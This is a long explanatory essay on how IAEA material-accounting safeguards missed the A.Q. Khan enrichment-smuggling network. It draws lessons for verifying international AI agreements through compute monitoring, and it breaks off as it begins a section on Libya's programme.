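# How nuclear safeguards missed the A.Q. Khan network, and what that implies for verifying AI agreements by monitoring compute

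## What nuclear safeguards were built to measure

Nuclear safeguards are the system of accounting, inspection and evaluation that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, uses to check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The agency's inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway. Most states now accept safeguards because they belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA verify its nuclear material.

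From the 1980s until 2003, a group of suppliers, workshops and middlemen around the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan sold uranium-enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, all of which had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Safeguards missed the trade for years, largely because of what inspectors measured. A similar question arises for artificial intelligence (AI), since several proposals for verifying an international AI agreement depend on counting specialised chips and monitoring their use.

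### Why inspectors count material

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. In practice, that means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are made by different industrial processes.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the useful isotope. Raising that share is called enrichment, and the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20% or more. Gas centrifuges, the machines Khan's customers wanted, are one way to enrich uranium. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but it forms in uranium fuel inside a working reactor. A state that wants it for a bomb must then separate it from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing.

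In a booklet explaining its safeguards system to outsiders, the IAEA (1983) gave several reasons for singling out nuclear plant and material. Nuclear weapons were uniquely destructive. Nuclear materials were also easy to detect and measure accurately, unlike poison gas or bacteria, and in the early years they were scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries.

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom kept nuclear technology strictly secret until the mid-1950s, then released most of it at a United Nations conference in 1955, withholding only enrichment technology. By 1983, at least ten countries had enrichment technology anyway. The IAEA expected embargoes to become steadily less effective and put its hopes in political commitments, backed by verification of nuclear material, which inspectors could still measure.

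### The standard agreement and its yardsticks

Non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all their nuclear material in peaceful use under safeguards. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or to purposes unknown, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Nobody could plan an inspection until "significant" and "timely" were defined in numbers.

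A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. It differs from a critical mass because it allows for losses during processing. The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary. The detection goals come from the 2001 edition and applied to states where the agency had not yet concluded that there were no undeclared activities.

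| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to convert it into weapon components | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | Days to weeks | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not in irradiated fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | As above | One to three months | Three months |
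| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural uranium) | Three to twelve months | One year |

Inspectors need to detect a theft of nuclear material before the state can turn it into bomb parts, so if that takes about a month, they should notice the theft within about a month.

The IAEA's conversion times assume that the state already has every conversion and manufacturing plant it needs, has rehearsed the processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the device. This is sensibly cautious for setting deadlines. But if planners take the rest of the bomb programme as given, nothing in the plan calls for inspectors to notice the state acquiring it, a consequence the glossaries do not spell out.

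### Balancing the books

Accounting begins with the state's own declaration. Each state runs a national system for recording nuclear material, and it must send the IAEA an initial report on everything its agreement covers within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA builds an opening inventory from that report and sends inspectors to check it. In this first phase, inspectors may visit any location where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that material is present. This access does not extend to a site that the state leaves out of its report unless an inspection indicates that material is there.

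The state also gives the IAEA design information for each plant. The IAEA uses this to divide the site into material balance areas, which are zones with known entrances and exits where operators and inspectors can measure the material passing through. The state and the IAEA then agree on a list of "strategic points" for routine inspection. After that, paragraph 76(c) of INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspectors' access to those points and the accounting records.

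After that, the work is much like a warehouse audit. The operator logs every receipt and shipment, plus changes inside the plant, such as plutonium forming in reactor fuel. The state reports these changes to the IAEA for every month in which they occur. If one plant ships a drum as 100 kg and the next plant weighs it at 95 kg, the 5 kg difference goes into the record too.

The operator then takes a physical inventory. In a plant that handles material in bulk, this means stopping the process, cleaning out the equipment and measuring what is there. The IAEA insisted on at least one complete inventory a year and found that few operators would tolerate more than two. Inspectors check the result by counting items and measuring a random sample with their own instruments.

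What remains is a subtraction. The difference between what the books show and what the inventory finds is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. At a reactor, where the material is in solid fuel assemblies that an inspector can count, the answer should be zero. Plants that process powders, liquids and gases almost never get zero, because no measurement is exact.

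A hypothetical plutonium fuel plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 490 kg, so its books show 130 kg. The year-end inventory finds 128.5 kg.

MUF = (120 + 500 − 490) − 128.5 = 1.5 kg

When a plutonium fuel plant checks its measured inventory against its records, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.5% (one standard deviation). On a throughput of 500 kg that is 2.5 kg, so a gap of 1.5 kg is within normal measurement error and probably doesn't mean that someone has stolen plutonium.

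If the IAEA accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and measurement errors are normally distributed, it should raise the alarm when the measured gap exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 4.1 kg. If the operator had removed a significant quantity, 8 kg, the gap would exceed that threshold about 94% of the time. In a plant ten times bigger, the standard deviation grows to 25 kg and the threshold to about 41 kg. Removing 8 kg would then set off the alarm about 9% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected when nothing is missing.

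In 1983 the IAEA put typical measurement uncertainty at around 1% and acknowledged that 1% of a large plant's throughput could exceed a significant quantity. It reported that it had set its inspection goal as high as five significant quantities at a few plants handling low-enriched uranium. It added that anyone who stole low-enriched uranium would still have to enrich it further or irradiate it in a reactor, which gave more chances of detection. That argument holds if the IAEA is inspecting the enrichment plant, but it is much weaker if the state has a second, undeclared one.

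Seals and cameras cover some of the time between inventories. A yearly inventory cannot meet a one-month detection goal, so inspectors seal containers that are not in use and later check whether anyone has opened them. In the early 1980s, pairs of tamper-proof film cameras photographed spent-fuel ponds at short intervals, and inspectors reviewed the film every two or three months. Under paragraph 29 of INFCIRC/153, these measures complement accountancy, which comes first. A paper for the IAEA's 1989 General Conference still described the inspection goals mainly as confirming that a plant's records were correct.

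Safeguards seem to have worked as a check on declared material. In 1982 the IAEA carried out almost 1,700 inspections at about 500 facilities and applied or checked 6,000 seals. Its inspectors found many anomalies every year, most of them minor, and resolved each one.

### What the accounts left out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids much more than its inspectors check. Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state may not receive a nuclear weapon from anyone, and may not seek or receive help in making one. Buying a bomb design is plainly a breach. But paragraph 1 of INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, confines safeguards to the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nuclear material is not diverted to explosives. A bomb design contains no nuclear material, so buying one doesn't change the material balance that inspectors check. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Statement for 2004* still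 described the agency's authority to verify the absence of weapons-development work as "very limited".

Equipment was in much the same position. The IAEA explained in 1983 that the principal object of safeguards under the treaty was material, not facilities as such, and that its right to inspect a plant said to contain no nuclear material was "somewhat unclear". Until 1992, under the standard arrangements, a state had to provide preliminary design information on a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material was due to enter it. A government could therefore build an enrichment hall and fill it with centrifuges before the reporting deadline. The deadline did not apply to workshops that only made centrifuge parts, to the machine tools inside them, or to the engineers who knew how to use those tools.

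Uranium came under full accounting only once it was pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Paragraph 33 exempts mining and ore processing, but states had to report exports and imports of less refined material unless it was for non-nuclear use.

Exporting countries, rather than IAEA inspectors, monitored nuclear equipment. They drew up lists of sensitive goods, first in the Zangger Committee, whose guidelines date from the 1970s, and then in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sent the IAEA its first guidelines in 1978. Exporting an item on the Zangger "trigger list" creates a requirement for safeguards, but those safeguards apply to the associated nuclear material. The IAEA belongs to neither group and takes no part in their work, so the people who licensed centrifuge parts and the people who audited uranium worked in separate institutions. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear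 Technology* summarises a talk that David Albright, who headed a research institute on proliferation, gave after the Khan network's exposure. Albright concluded that the IAEA still had to be given the tools to detect dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to request special inspections when it considers a state's information inadequate. Inspectors can then visit places beyond the agreed strategic points, but only after consultation and with the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which may demand action it considers essential and urgent. In 1983 the IAEA said that its inspectors had no right to search a country for unreported facilities, that it could not run intelligence operations, and that no state would let foreign inspectors roam its territory.

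The agency also argued that people should not exaggerate this limitation, and its reasons are worth setting out because the Khan case tests them:

- Exporting and importing states in the treaty both report transfers of nuclear material, so a discrepancy between the two reports would show up. The agency regarded collusion between two states as improbable.
- Inspectors get to know the plants they visit, and would report any undeclared material they came across there.
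- National intelligence services would probably spot the construction of any significant secret facility, and could tell the Board.

Cross-checking trade reports works for nuclear material moving between countries that both report it, but it can't detect a crate of machined aluminium or sales by a seller outside the treaty. Familiarity with declared plants helps only at those plants. The remaining source of information was intelligence, which the IAEA didn't control and had no right to see.

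### Correct is not the same as complete

A declaration is correct if what it contains is accurate, and complete if it contains everything it should. Material accountancy is a strong test of correctness. It can also help test completeness inside a declared plant, where an unexplained surplus or shortage may be a sign of unreported activity, but it provides almost no information about a building missing from the declaration.

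The IAEA's legal mandate was broader than its practice. Paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities, whether or not the state has reported it. But the agency concentrated on declared material at declared sites, and had little information about, or access to, anything else. That began to change in the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states with comprehensive agreements. The change led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives the IAEA wider information and access.

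One paragraph of the IAEA's statement for 2004 shows how a state's declaration can be correct but far from complete. It covers 61 states that were applying both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all the declared nuclear material in those states had stayed in peaceful activities or was otherwise accounted for. It also reported that three of the 61 had earlier carried out nuclear activities without declaring them. The statement goes on to discuss Iran, Libya and South Korea. The two findings are compatible because Libya's declared inventory could balance while the programme that mattered was outside it.

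For states without the protocol, the IAEA said that it lacked a sufficient technical basis to conclude that there was no undeclared activity, even when it saw no sign of any.

### States outside the system

Comprehensive safeguards bind only the non-nuclear-weapon states that have accepted them. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, under which they list civilian material or plants and the IAEA selects some to inspect. These agreements do not cover their weapons programmes.

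States that had not joined the treaty could sign a narrower agreement covering only specified items, such as a reactor that a foreign supplier would sell only under such an agreement. In 1983, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were running unsafeguarded nuclear facilities alongside safeguarded ones. The treaty did not oblige them to report the unsafeguarded facilities or what those facilities produced. South Africa later joined the treaty, but the other three were still under item-specific agreements in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

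According to an IAEA booklet, more than 98% of the world's nuclear facilities outside the nuclear-weapon states were under safeguards at the end of 1982. The booklet also repeated a common saying that "the true risk of nuclear proliferation starts where IAEA safeguards end", meaning that a country like Pakistan might build a bomb in its own unsafeguarded plants. It did not discuss whether such a country might supply enrichment technology to states inside the system, where inspectors were counting declared material.

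### The AI terms

The comparison with AI needs four terms. A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, a long list of learned numbers that a program applies to the user's input. Training is the heavy computation that produces the weights by repeatedly adjusting them using data. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write software. Compute is the computing power that training and inference use, supplied mostly by specialised AI chips in data centres; analysts usually measure a training run by the total number of operations it takes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat chips as the basis of AI development, and two of the three policy goals they examine are locating the chips and checking that known ones are not doing a large training run. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*,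 observes that those who borrow the IAEA's model for AI usually apply it to compute for training or inference. Compute then takes the place that uranium and plutonium have in the nuclear accounts. However, anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run a model without having trained it.

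## How the Khan network acquired and sold nuclear technology

Pakistan built its first centrifuges from copied designs that others had spent years developing. Acquisition by transfer means getting designs, parts, material or a finished product from someone else, by purchase, gift or theft. The Khan network first did this for Pakistan and later offered it to other countries.

### The theft from URENCO

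Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges through a consortium called URENCO. Its Dutch partner gave some of the research to a subcontractor, FDO, which hired Khan in May 1972. *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) reports that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting. He had no clearance for the plant, but his employers let him go there many times.

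India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. That September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year the Dutch partner asked Khan to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. When he left for Pakistan in December 1975, he took copies of blueprints and the contact details of nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

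Tam Dalyell, a British member of parliament, argued in a House of Commons debate that the list of companies may have mattered as much as the blueprints (Hansard, 1979). He said plenty of people already understood the physics of a bomb, but a country with a tiny industrial base also needed to know where to buy the parts it could not make. Pakistan was already looking for parts in August 1975, before Khan left, when a physicist at its embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company about inverters, which control centrifuge motors.

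Nobody knows exactly how much Khan copied. A secret inquiry report from July 1979, obtained by the Dutch radio programme Argos (2004), concluded that he was in a position to gather all the centrifuge knowledge that FDO held. The investigators thought he might even have seen drawings of the 4M, then the most modern model. Until Argos obtained the report, the usual assumption was that he had stolen outdated designs. The finding concerns his opportunity to copy and doesn't prove that he copied everything. A stocktake at FDO would not have settled the question either, because copying a drawing leaves the original in place.

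### Warnings and missed arrests

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, worked with Khan and became suspicious of him. In *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), the Dutch Ministry of the Interior accepted that Veerman made two anonymous telephone calls to FDO's parent company in 1975 to report a foreign colleague, though it could not establish whether he gave Khan's name. In September 1976, nine months after Khan's departure, Veerman described his suspicions in detail to the parent company's directors, with an officer of the Dutch security service present.

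In mid-1977 Khan wrote to Veerman asking for photographs of secret equipment, and Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. By Veerman's account, a director said the letter would be dangerous for the company if the police got it, and that it would be better to burn it. Veerman refused to hand it over. FDO dismissed him the following year, citing a shortage of work. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that his warnings had contributed to his dismissal.

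According to Laufer, Dutch intelligence began monitoring Khan soon after he joined FDO because he kept asking about technical matters outside his own projects. FDO moved him off enrichment work in October 1975, and he left two months later.

Britain and West Germany heard nothing about this for years. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the Commons that under the partnership's rules, all three governments had to approve before a national of any other country could see confidential information. Nobody had asked for approval in Khan's case, and the joint committee learned of the apparent breach only long afterwards. Pakistan was buying equipment in the meantime, and Britain did not control exports of the relevant inverters until November 1978. Dalyell suggested that British officials might have realised sooner why Pakistan wanted the inverters if the Dutch had told them about Khan.

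The American role is less clear. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, told Dutch radio in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so the agency could follow him (Dawn, *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*). An American spokesman declined to comment on his account (Dawn, *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*). Laufer also reports that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan, but dates this to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Khan was already working in Pakistan.

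The Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, debated the affair in January 2006. Several members recalled the justice minister's statement that he had found no source for American interference. One pointed out that the minister had also admitted that the criminal file on Khan was missing, and asked which files he had consulted.

That file came from the only attempt to prosecute Khan. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because he had not been properly summoned. Dawn reported that the judge from the first trial later connected the missing file with Lubbers's story. The Dutch archives inspectorate thought it more likely that the court had destroyed the file under its normal rules, though it could not rule out other explanations.

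Pakistan had been enriching uranium since 1978, so by the time of the trial, arresting Khan could hardly have stopped its enrichment program. The best chance to stop it by arresting him was in 1975, when he was still in the Netherlands and Dutch intelligence was watching him.

### From buying to selling

Bhutto gave Khan control of Pakistan's enrichment programme in 1976, along with a laboratory that later became the A.Q. Khan Research Laboratories (KRL). The laboratory's first working centrifuge was the P-1, which has an aluminium rotor. Its successor, the P-2, derives from the German G-2 and has a rotor of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, so it can spin faster and enrich more uranium. Laufer traces the P-1 to the German G-1, but Albright and Hinderstein's *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006) reports that inspectors who saw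 Iran's version of the P-1 recognised a Dutch design.

Pakistan's industry was too weak to build either machine without help, so Khan bought parts, metals and machine tools abroad through European engineers and traders, some of whom had known him in the Netherlands. They learned to order from companies that would not ask questions and to hide where the goods were going, skills that were just as useful for supplying another country.

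Around the mid-1980s KRL was moving to the P-2 centrifuge and had P-1 parts left over. Khan also reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence agencies apparently missed the change because they assumed all the orders were for Pakistan's own programme. Even a complete list of his purchases would not have exposed the surplus unless the agencies also knew how many centrifuges Pakistan was building.

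Khan may have started looking for customers before he had much surplus to sell. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) describes a meeting in January 1984 at which he offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official. Libya turned him down because it lacked trained people. It left the meeting out of the supposedly complete history it gave the IAEA in 2003. The IAEA learned of these early contacts from members of the network in 2007.

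KRL did some of its advertising in public. From 1987, its scientists published papers on centrifuge design with details that Western governments would have classified. Albright and Hinderstein think the papers may have helped attract buyers, and they attribute the trade to several motives, including profit, business for Khan's foreign partners, pan-Islamic feeling and resentment of Western controls on nuclear technology.

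### Documents, parts, uranium and advice

The network sold documents, components, nuclear material, and training or advice. Only the nuclear material was something that the IAEA's accounts could register.

The documents came from Khan and Pakistan, and included drawings and manufacturing instructions for the P-1 and P-2, lists of suppliers, and plans for a nuclear weapon. The weapon plans Libya received, which Pakistan had obtained from China in the early 1980s, were for a warhead China tested in 1966. They came with handwritten English notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, infer that the note-takers worked for Khan, because the notes include scornful remarks about a rival Pakistani weapons programme.

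Khan had commercial reasons to include the warhead design. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) argues that the plans encouraged customers to buy the much more expensive centrifuges, and that a Chinese design wasn't obviously traceable to Pakistan. Couriers or intermediaries could carry such documents anywhere without changing the buyer's material balance. The IAEA says it worked out the likely route of most of the weapon information that reached Libya, but its report doesn't describe that route.

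Pakistan supplied complete centrifuges, many of them retired P-1s, while workshops in other countries made new parts. The goods travelled by air directly from Pakistan or by sea through Dubai. A new centrifuge contains no uranium until someone feeds uranium gas into it, so inspectors had no material to count. Used machines carried traces of uranium, and after Libya gave up its programme, the IAEA compared particles on Libyan equipment with samples from Pakistani components. The results were consistent with Libya's claim that the contamination had come from abroad. But such traces were too small to show up in accounts kept in kilograms, and inspectors could take samples only once they knew where the machines were.

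Accountancy should have detected the network's supply of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Libya received about 2 tonnes of it in 2000 and 2001. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai and Khan's chief middleman, said Khan had told him of a shipment by air from Pakistan. The IAEA traced the cylinders' route but could not determine where the gas came from, because its impurities matched nothing in the agency's databases. According to Laufer, some evidence pointed to North Korea, though investigators still suspected Pakistan.

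The IAEA had considered collusion between buyer and seller improbable when it relied on comparing trade reports. But Libya hid the import, and if the gas came from Pakistan, no comprehensive safeguards agreement required Pakistan to report the export, so the reports would have shown no discrepancy.

The shipment was also small by the IAEA's standards. Its two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride contained about 1.35 tonnes of uranium, roughly a seventh of the significant quantity for natural uranium. Libya had explored buying 20 tonnes, which would have contained about 13.5 tonnes of uranium, more than the significant quantity.

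Training and advice came from the middlemen as well as from Khan. Tahir alleged that Peter Griffin, a British businessman, twice arranged for seven or eight Libyan technicians to go to Spain and learn to operate a lathe. The lathe was for a workshop that would make centrifuge parts. The network also promised to help Libya assemble and run its plant, and a middleman discussed technical problems with Iranian officials. None of this adds or removes uranium, and a lathe course would look ordinary to anyone who didn't know what the students were going to make.

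### Who did what

Tahir told Malaysian police that the network was loose and had no rigid hierarchy, though he had an obvious reason to say so because investigators regarded him as Khan's deputy. The IAEA found that the centrifuge know-how came from one source, while intermediaries coordinated deliveries and subcontracted manufacturing to companies elsewhere. It listed 13 countries involved in making and shipping parts for Libya's P-2 order.

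Payments were fairly centralised too. Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* reports evidence that one family of suppliers received 25.6 million Swiss francs, of which 22.5 million came from Tahir. A few people seem to have handled the designs and the money, even though the manufacturing was widely scattered.

The table shows the main participants outside Pakistan. Some of these roles rest on Tahir's statements to the police, and others on court cases.

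| Participant | Base | Role | Legal outcome by 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B.S.A. Tahir | Dubai | Organised orders, shipping and payments | Malaysia held him for four years without charge |
| Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco | Switzerland | Supplied parts and machine tools; Urs oversaw production in Malaysia | Pleaded guilty in 2012 |
| Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) | Malaysia | Made stationary aluminium parts | No prosecution |
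| Several workshops | Turkey | Assembled motors, power supplies and ring magnets | Case unfinished |
| Gotthard Lerch | Switzerland | Responsible for making the equipment that feeds gas into centrifuges and removes it | Sentenced to five and a half years in Germany; served two |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | South Africa | Worked with Lerch on that equipment | Five years of conditional imprisonment, mostly house arrest |

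SCOPE shows how a company could make centrifuge parts without knowing it. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) described a factory with about 30 permanent staff that normally machined parts for vehicles and other equipment. In 2001 Tahir offered it work that he said was for the oil and gas industry, and sent Urs Tinner to help run production. The factory bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The metal needed no export licence because it was not on any control list. SCOPE made 14 types of component and shipped them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or roughly $3.4 million at the time.

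Tinner took back the drawings for each part once the part was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He told the staff he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk.

Malaysian nuclear experts later examined photographs of parts that Western governments had seized on their way to Libya. The experts could not confirm that the parts came from a centrifuge, and wrote that the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components". Malaysia had an interest in clearing its own company, and parts are harder to identify from photographs than in person. Still, the experts' failure to identify them makes it plausible that machinists working on an oil and gas order did not recognise them either.

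The police also argued that SCOPE had not broken any rule of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the IAEA controlled nuclear material and not centrifuge components. That was an overstatement, since the treaty sets conditions on exports of specially designed enrichment equipment. But it roughly described what inspectors in Malaysia were checking.

SCOPE made about 15% of the components for Libya, according to Albright and Hinderstein. The network chose each workshop for the kind of part it could make. In South Africa, Tradefin built the system for moving gas in and out of the centrifuges. It also tried to make the P-2's steel rotors but failed. Police who raided its factory found a two-storey steel structure packed into 11 freight containers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

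Some suppliers knew what their work was for. Tradefin's Johan Meyer admitted to prosecutors that he knew the equipment was for an enrichment plant. The Tinners admitted knowing as early as 1998 or 1999 that they were helping a nuclear weapons programme. The network needed a few people like this to coordinate the work, but it could hide its purpose from the rest.

Most of the goods found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some more than once. Workshops sent parts there with false end-user certificates, which are documents stating who will use the goods and for what. People in Dubai then repacked the parts and sent them on. Dubai's free trade zone had few meaningful controls, so an exporting country might see only a sale of machined aluminium to a trading company in the Gulf.

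The network also stored equipment and did business in Dubai. Libya ordered centrifuge equipment in 1991, but the United Nations imposed an embargo the following year, and much of the order stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later saw some of this equipment and received part of it. Tahir said Iran paid about $3 million in cash for two containers of used centrifuges, and that the money arrived in two briefcases at the Dubai apartment where Khan stayed.

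### The electronic designs

In its 2008 report on Libya, the IAEA expressed a general concern that much of the network's sensitive information, including information on centrifuges and nuclear weapon design, existed in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. The agency also found that members of the network held documents on shaping highly enriched uranium and testing weapon components that were more up to date than a related document in Iran.

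Swiss investigators seized the Tinners' computer files in 2004 and had trouble breaking the encryption. Albright reports that the files included designs for weapons that were smaller and more sophisticated than the Chinese warhead and would have fitted on Iranian and North Korean missiles. Albright also reports that Pakistani officials concluded the designs must have come from their own arsenal. Khan denied in an interview that he or Pakistan had anything to do with what was on the computers, as reported in Swissinfo's *Pakistani nuclear expert denies supplying plans*.

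In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of the seized material, which Albright and Rietz put at about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives. The government said it wanted to keep the weapon plans away from terrorists and other states. Albright and Rietz think the government was also trying to make the prosecution collapse, under pressure from the United States, because the Tinners had worked for the CIA.

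The order did not eliminate even all the copies in Switzerland. Officials had missed some important records, and investigators had already shared evidence with other governments and the IAEA. In *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (2011), the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland said that an examining magistrate had recovered copies of some files, while others were lost for good. More copies turned up in the federal prosecutor's archive at the end of 2008. They included 58 pages on making nuclear weapons, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. The authorities later destroyed those as well.

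A government that can't find every copy in its own offices has little hope of finding those that smugglers may have hidden abroad. A senior IAEA official told Albright that other people were bound to have received the designs. An investigator quoted in International Business Times' *Book accuses US, Swiss of nuclear cover-up* said that the Tinners had duplicated the files while living in different countries. Neither man could say who held the copies, so these are informed suspicions, though nobody can disprove them.

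Copying a file leaves the original in place, so it doesn't create a gap in the inventory as stealing plutonium does. Investigators who find one copy still can't tell how many others exist. They might learn from emails, computer logs or a confession that someone had made a copy, but they could never establish that none had escaped by counting files. The same is true of a file containing an AI model's weights.

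A buyer still has to be able to build what a design describes. Libya received its weapon documents in late 2001 or early 2002, but the IAEA found no sign that it had used them and judged that it could not make the components. Copies of the documents are more dangerous in a country with better factories, and they remain usable while a country builds those factories.

### Offers that failed, and a possible fourth customer

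In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary claiming to represent Khan approached Iraqi intelligence. *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2004) describes the Iraqi memo on the meeting. The intermediary said Khan would provide a bomb design, help Iraq enrich uranium, and obtain materials from Western Europe through a company Khan owned in Dubai. The price was $5 million up front, plus a 10% commission on everything the network bought for Iraq.

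Iraq's nuclear weapons team suspected the offer was a sting operation, because Pakistan was an American ally, and advised asking for a sample. The team's reply, published with the Institute for Science and International Security's *Khan's Bomb Offer to Saddam's Iraq* (2010), still showed interest and focused on weapon design, the help it needed most. Former leaders of the programme later told inspectors that no sample came. War broke out three months after the offer, so Iraq may have run out of time.

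United Nations inspectors found these papers in 1995, so the IAEA had written evidence of the trade eight years before the network was exposed. It questioned Iraq and Pakistan, but both Khan and the Pakistani government denied making any offer. The IAEA had been unable to establish whether the offer was genuine by the time its inspectors left Iraq in 1998.

The Iraqi papers describe a bomb design, help with enrichment and a company in Dubai. The network later sold Libya much the same package, which makes the papers more believable. The network reportedly also approached Egypt, Syria and perhaps Saudi Arabia, but there is no firm evidence that any of them bought anything. Khan's travels in Afghanistan led to suspicions, still unproven, that he or his associates had offered help to al-Qaeda.

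Khan confessed to supplying Libya, Iran and North Korea. Albright and Rietz state that members of the network, perhaps including the Tinners, also supplied India's centrifuge programme, but they give no evidence for this in their account of the Tinner trial. The claim is surprising because Khan had spent his career helping Pakistan match India. However, they refer to members of the network, not to Khan himself. The suppliers were independent businessmen, and Friedrich Tinner had sent goods to Iraq's centrifuge programme in 1990, though Jordan impounded them. A European supplier could also have sold to India without Khan's approval or knowledge.

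The network may have had other buyers. In 2006 Albright and Hinderstein thought it possible that workshops had made parts for Libya that went to an unknown customer instead. They regarded Libya as the only case in which investigators had a fairly complete picture of what the network had supplied.

### What Pakistan's government knew

Khan took sole responsibility when he confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him and placed him under house arrest, and the government maintained that he had acted without its knowledge. By 2008 Khan was saying his confession had not been voluntary, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, and he later claimed he had only followed government orders. Neither account is very good evidence of whether the government was involved, since the confession protected the government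 and the later claim protected Khan.

There is more reason to suspect that the Pakistani state was involved in the deals with North Korea than in those with the other customers. KRL was a state laboratory, and it was developing a missile with North Korean help. Khan visited North Korea at least 13 times, and military personnel from KRL travelled with him. Defence programmes were exempt from Pakistan's normal export controls. Pakistan was also short of foreign currency in 1996, so paying for missile technology with enrichment technology would have been attractive. Khan claimed that the army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, knew about such an exchange. Karamat denied this and said he had never visited North Korea.

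Albright and Rietz conclude that Khan sold to Libya and Iran without government authority, and went beyond what the government had approved for North Korea. This fits the Libyan order reasonably well, because the network had most of the P-2 parts made in other countries, and the Pakistani government could have missed parts that never entered Pakistan. It is harder to explain how complete centrifuges left Pakistan by air without any official noticing, but Khan was a national hero, and help from a few officers might have been enough.

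Pakistan's government seems to have had at least some warning. Musharraf forced Khan out of KRL in March 2001 and later admitted that suspicions of proliferation were a critical factor, yet the network kept supplying Libya for more than two years. Pakistan might have investigated and failed to find the foreign workshops, or it might have preferred not to look very hard at the man who had built its enrichment programme. It detained many of his colleagues after the scandal broke but prosecuted none of them in the following years. It let the IAEA send Khan written questions but not interview him.

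## Libya: a weapons programme bought as a kit

Libya first tried to buy a finished bomb. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*, a country profile from an American non-profit, lists a reported approach to China in 1970 and an alleged one to India in 1978, both unsuccessful. Libya had little more success buying the factories openly. The French government blocked a sale of enrichment equipment in 1973 and later cancelled a large reactor. In 1982 Libya tried and failed to buy a Belgian plant for making uranium tetrafluoride, which is one chemical step short of the gas that centrifuges use.

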